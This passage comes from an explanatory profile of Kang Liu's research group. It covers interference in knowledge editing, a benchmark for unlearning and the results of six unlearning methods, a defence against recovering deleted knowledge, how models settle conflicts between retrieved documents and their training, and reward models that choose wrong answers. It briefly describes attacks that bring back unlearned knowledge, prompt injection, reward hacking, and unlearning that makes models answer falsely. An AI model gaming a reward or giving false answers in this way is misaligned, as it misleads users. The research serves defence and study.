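The edit did not target Bukovsky, but his score also falls, by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the model now gives his native language as French too. These numbers are invented, but the pair of men comes from the paper. In the first layer of four real models, their overlap was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J, although different companies made them.

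Keys overlap because a network has to represent more things than it has dimensions. In three dimensions, only three directions can all be at right angles to each other, so if a network represents six things there, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Hu and colleagues measured it for 128 facts in 11 models and found it in every layer of every model. Most of the overlaps were close to zero, and in general they were closer to zero in larger models of the same family.

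The two explanations fit together, since the disturbance is the overlap multiplied by the size of the change. Choosing a better layer can make the change smaller, but other facts will overlap there too. The superposition paper calls superposition the fundamental reason that repeated editing fails, and says that the disturbance grows in proportion to the number of edits. The first claim is plausible for this family of methods, but the second may be too pessimistic, because disturbances in different directions should partly cancel out. The largest model studied had 13 billion parameters, and the trend across the models suggests that each edit would do less damage in larger ones.

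The formula also doesn't cover every way of updating a model. Other groups have left the original weights alone and stored corrections in an external memory or in extra parameters. This avoids the interference, but Hu and colleagues say such methods usually generalize poorly and need more storage as edits accumulate. In principle, an editing method could also restrict each change to directions that a list of protected keys doesn't use. That would protect the facts on the list, but there are only so many unused directions, and the list would never be complete.

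### Continual learning and other current work

In 2026 the group worked on continual learning, in which a model trains on one dataset after another and should keep what it learned earlier. The difficulty is similar to that of repeated editing, since new training can overwrite old knowledge. SpaRTA and PaRSP are part of this work. Another 2026 project, SHIP, is about mapping between instructions and a model's parameters.

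Liu still publishes on knowledge graphs, retrieval and agents. In CogMG, a June 2024 preprint listed in dblp, a language model and a knowledge graph supplement each other, much as recommended in the survey.

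## What does his work say about the safety and reliability of language models?

In 2024, Liu and his colleagues tested methods for deleting knowledge from language models and found that they usually left some of it behind and damaged other knowledge that the model should have kept. The group has also studied how models respond to documents that contradict what they learned in training, and why automatic scoring can pick the wrong answer. Liu has no known public position on AI risk.

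### Why delete knowledge?

Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons for doing this. Models can memorize social security numbers, reproduce copyrighted books, or help someone develop a biological weapon. European data protection law also gives people a "right to be forgotten". A developer could train a new model without the unwanted documents, but doing this for every request would cost far too much.

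Earlier benchmarks supplied the text the model should forget, such as the Harry Potter books or questions and answers about invented authors. Jin and colleagues consider this unrealistic because handing over private documents a second time could leak them, and most developers of open models don't publish their training data. A single fact may also come from many documents, which nobody could track down.

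RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) provides only the original model and the name of a person to forget, usually with a short description. To get training text, the researchers had the model write about the person, then applied the unlearning methods to the output.

The targets are 200 famous people, chosen by how often readers view their Wikipedia pages. They suit a benchmark because most models know about them and it is fairly clear which facts concern them. But they are less like the cases that worry developers, such as a private address, which may appear in only a few training documents, or dangerous knowledge of biology, which has no clear boundary.

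### How the benchmark measures forgetting

The benchmark has 13,131 questions about its targets. Of these, 3,268 are fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 are ordinary questions, and 6,984 are harder questions designed to draw out knowledge that the model seems to have lost. Some of the harder ones are multiple choice, and others are in French, German or Spanish. GPT-4 drafted the questions from Wikipedia, and the researchers kept those that LLaMA3 8B could answer.

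The score is the share of the correct answer that appears in the model's reply:

score = 100 × (longest run of matching words in the same order, allowing gaps) ÷ (words in the correct answer)

If the correct answer is "the Overlook Hotel" and the model replies "a hotel called the Overlook", two of the answer's three words appear in the same order in the reply, so the reply scores 67. A lower score means the model has forgotten more.

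Another 11,379 questions test neighbouring facts. A model that has forgotten Stephen King shouldn't be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. Standard tests then check reasoning, fluency and general knowledge.

### What the six methods achieved

The simplest method, in-context unlearning, instructs the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. Representation engineering shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with knowledge of the person. Rejection tuning trains the model to reply "I do not know the answer". Direct preference optimization trains it to prefer made-up statements about the person to true ones.

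Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by making text about the person less probable. If it goes on too long, the model starts to produce nonsense. Negative preference optimization adds a brake. If *p* is the current probability of a piece of text, *p₀* its original probability and β a chosen constant, training tries to reduce:

loss = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The pressure to lower the probability *p* weakens as *p* falls, which does not happen under gradient ascent. With β = 1, the pressure drops to 18 percent of its initial strength once *p* is a tenth of *p₀*.

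Jin and colleagues tested the methods on LLaMA3 8B, forgetting one person at a time and averaging over 100 people. The last four rows are for versions that could change all of the model's parameters:

| Method | Gaps | Ordinary questions | Harder questions | Neighbouring facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| In-context unlearning | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 | 48.2 |
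| Representation engineering | 29.8 | 33.6 | 37.8 | 42.6 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| Direct preference optimization | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 55.2 | 25.8 |
| Negative preference optimization | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| Rejection tuning | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 | 59.3 |

Lower is better in the first three score columns, and higher is better in the last two. In-context unlearning has the lowest scores for the target, but it doesn't change the parameters, so the knowledge is still in the model. It also depends on how well a model follows instructions. On the smaller Phi-3, it reduced the overall score for the target only from 51.8 to 36.0, while gradient ascent reduced it to 21.6.

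After rejection tuning, the model answered few ordinary questions about the person but still filled in most of the blanks, so it had mainly learned to refuse. One kind of question therefore isn't enough to test whether knowledge has been deleted. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization are better compromises, although both left a good deal of knowledge in the model. They also tend to make the model give false answers instead of declining, which could mislead a user who doesn't know about the deletion.

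Another test compared the probabilities the model assigned to passages about the target and to unrelated passages. Successful unlearning should make the passages about the target much less probable than the unrelated ones. Nearly all the methods failed this test when they used text the model had generated itself. Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text produced a clear gap, but it also made the unrelated passages much less probable, which suggests fairly broad damage.

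Forgetting several people at once was harder still. Gradient ascent began to break the model at 30 people, and neither form of preference optimization could make it forget the targets while preserving the rest. Rejection tuning was more stable, but that is little help to a developer who needs the information removed.

### Making deletion more robust

Two months later, *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reported that supposedly deleted knowledge could resurface in answer to more than half of the test questions. Its defence, latent adversarial unlearning, prepares the model during unlearning to resist attempts to recover the knowledge.

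Any change to the wording of a question also changes the vectors inside the network. The defence works on those vectors directly, which is much faster than searching through possible wordings. It first finds a small vector δ that makes the unwanted answer as probable as possible when added at one layer. It then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that the answer is improbable even with δ in place. For a question *x* and an unwanted answer *y*, the whole procedure is:

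min over θ of [max over δ of log p(y | x, δ, θ)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ κ

The limit κ keeps δ small. In their main experiments, the researchers added δ at layer 4 and took six steps to find it each time. Adding it at early layers worked best, and adding it at the deepest layers made little difference. Even a small random vector helped somewhat.

They combined the defence with gradient ascent and negative preference optimization. On LLaMA-3.1 8B, the results were:

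| Method | Questions about the target | Neighbouring facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 72.0 | 61.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.4 | 41.4 | 48.7 |
| Gradient ascent with the defence | 30.2 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| Negative preference optimization | 38.3 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| Negative preference optimization with the defence | 18.7 | 58.6 | 61.4 |

The defence halved the model's remaining knowledge of the target and moderately reduced its knowledge of neighbouring facts when combined with negative preference optimization. It did serious damage when combined with gradient ascent. Yuan and colleagues claim almost no effect on general abilities, which is fair for negative preference optimization but not for gradient ascent. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on other text prevented most of the harm to general knowledge.

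The defence also made recovery harder but did not prevent it. In a test on ten unlearned models, recovery attempts raised scores nearly twice as much without the defence as with it. These attempts used only the questions put to the models, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if someone trained a model further.

Liu's group returned to unlearning in 2025 with RULE, and other researchers still refer to its earlier benchmark, RWKU. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a paper on how far the effects of unlearning should spread, cites RWKU along with benchmarks for invented authors and hazardous knowledge. The largest model in either of the group's 2024 papers had only 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether their results hold for current models.

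### When a document contradicts the model

Developers often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to a model's prompt. This can correct outdated knowledge, but a false document can also override a correct answer. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with prompts that stated a false capital for a country, such as Rome for France, and then asked for the country's capital.

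They looked mainly at attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 of them. Some heads in the later layers, which the paper calls memory heads, supply the answer the model learned in training ("Paris"), while context heads copy the answer from the prompt ("Rome"). The conflict arises where the model combines their outputs.

To find the heads that support the prompt's answer, the researchers ran the model on the normal prompt and on one with a placeholder instead of the false capital. They then ran the normal prompt again, replacing the output of a single head with its output from the placeholder run. A head's importance is the resulting change in the model's preference:

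importance = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] before the swap − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] after the swap

Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for Rome and 0.2 for Paris before the swap, and 0.4 and 0.5 after it. The difference falls from 0.5 to −0.1, so the head's importance is 0.6, which means it strongly favours the prompt. A similar calculation finds the heads that favour memory. Setting the outputs of the opposing heads to zero then pushes the model towards the chosen source without further training.

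Across eight models, this raised the average share of answers based on memory from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. The opposite intervention raised the share based on the prompt from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. Attention heads chosen using facts about capitals also worked for other facts, though sometimes less well. For questions about countries, the share of GPT-2 XL's answers based on memory rose only from 37.2 to 50.9 percent.

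A plain instruction sometimes worked nearly as well as removing heads. LLaMA2-7B followed the prompt 96.6 percent of the time when told to, and 97.4 percent of the time with heads removed. But when the false capital was in a longer document, the instruction worked only 2.2 percent of the time, compared with 73.4 percent for removing heads. In the simple test, telling the same model to rely on its memory made it do so less often.

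The method lets a developer choose a source, but it doesn't determine which source is right. Jin and colleagues also warn that the heads may have other functions, and they didn't test how removing them affects the model's other abilities. They suggest the method could protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document. This is speculative, since their experiments used false facts and no hidden instructions.

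A 2026 method from Liu's group, BrPr, has the model write out its existing knowledge before it considers the documents. In the French example, it would write "Paris" before considering the text about Rome. According to the abstract on *Kang Liu*, the ACL archive's author page, training builds this step into the parameters, so the finished model can save time by not writing it out. The abstract reports better resistance to conflicting and irrelevant documents but gives no figures.

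Starting from memory makes sense when the documents are unreliable, but it could make the model too likely to reject a correction when its own knowledge is out of date. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026), from another group, addresses the same trade-off by training models to resist misleading text while still using documents that help.

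### When automatic scoring picks the wrong answer

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers. Developers can use one during training, or afterwards to choose the best of several answers. Its score only approximates what people want, such as correctness or safety. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues warn in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that optimizing too hard for an imperfect score can undermine those goals.

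*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao et al., 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, examined how reward models fail on reasoning problems. It compared picking the answer a reward model scored highest with taking a majority vote. The reward models helped on hard questions but did worse than the vote on easy ones. They also made more mistakes as the number of answers grew, and when the settings made the answers more varied.

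The main cause seems to be rare wrong answers. For most questions, the highest-scoring wrong answer was one the language model had produced only a few times. Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model scores such answers unreliably because they are unlike its training examples. Generating more answers produces more of these rare wrong ones, and only one needs a high enough score to be chosen.

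The CRISP method groups solutions by final answer and adds up the scores in each group. If three solutions end in 12 and score 0.6 each, their total of 1.8 beats a single solution that ends in 17 and scores 0.9. If all the solutions give the same answer, the program stops. Otherwise, it uses the opening steps of the best solutions to generate another round.

CRISP raised the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B on 500 mathematics problems to 67 percent when it used a reward model that scores each step of a solution. The best competing method reached 62 percent, and the majority vote reached 57 percent. When the reward model scored only the complete solution, CRISP reached 49 percent, less than the majority vote, so it still depends heavily on a good reward model.

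The finding is relevant to safety because developers also use reward models to judge whether answers are harmful. Rare answers could cause the same problem there, but Li and colleagues tested only reasoning tasks. Their remedy would also be hard to apply there, since replies to a request for advice don't usually end in a single answer that a program can count.

### Public views on AI risk

There is no known talk, interview, panel appearance or signed statement in which Liu discusses AI risk or governance. He may have done so somewhere, but without a record of it, we can't tell whether advanced AI worries him or whether he supports regulation.

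The 2023 survey comes closest to a general statement. In it, Chen and colleagues name hallucination (the generation of false statements) and poor interpretability among the basic limits of large models. This assessment concerns technical shortcomings, and all four authors share it. The remarks about privacy and biological weapons in RWKU are even weaker evidence of Liu's own opinions, because the paper has nine authors and researchers routinely open with such remarks to explain why a problem is worth studying.
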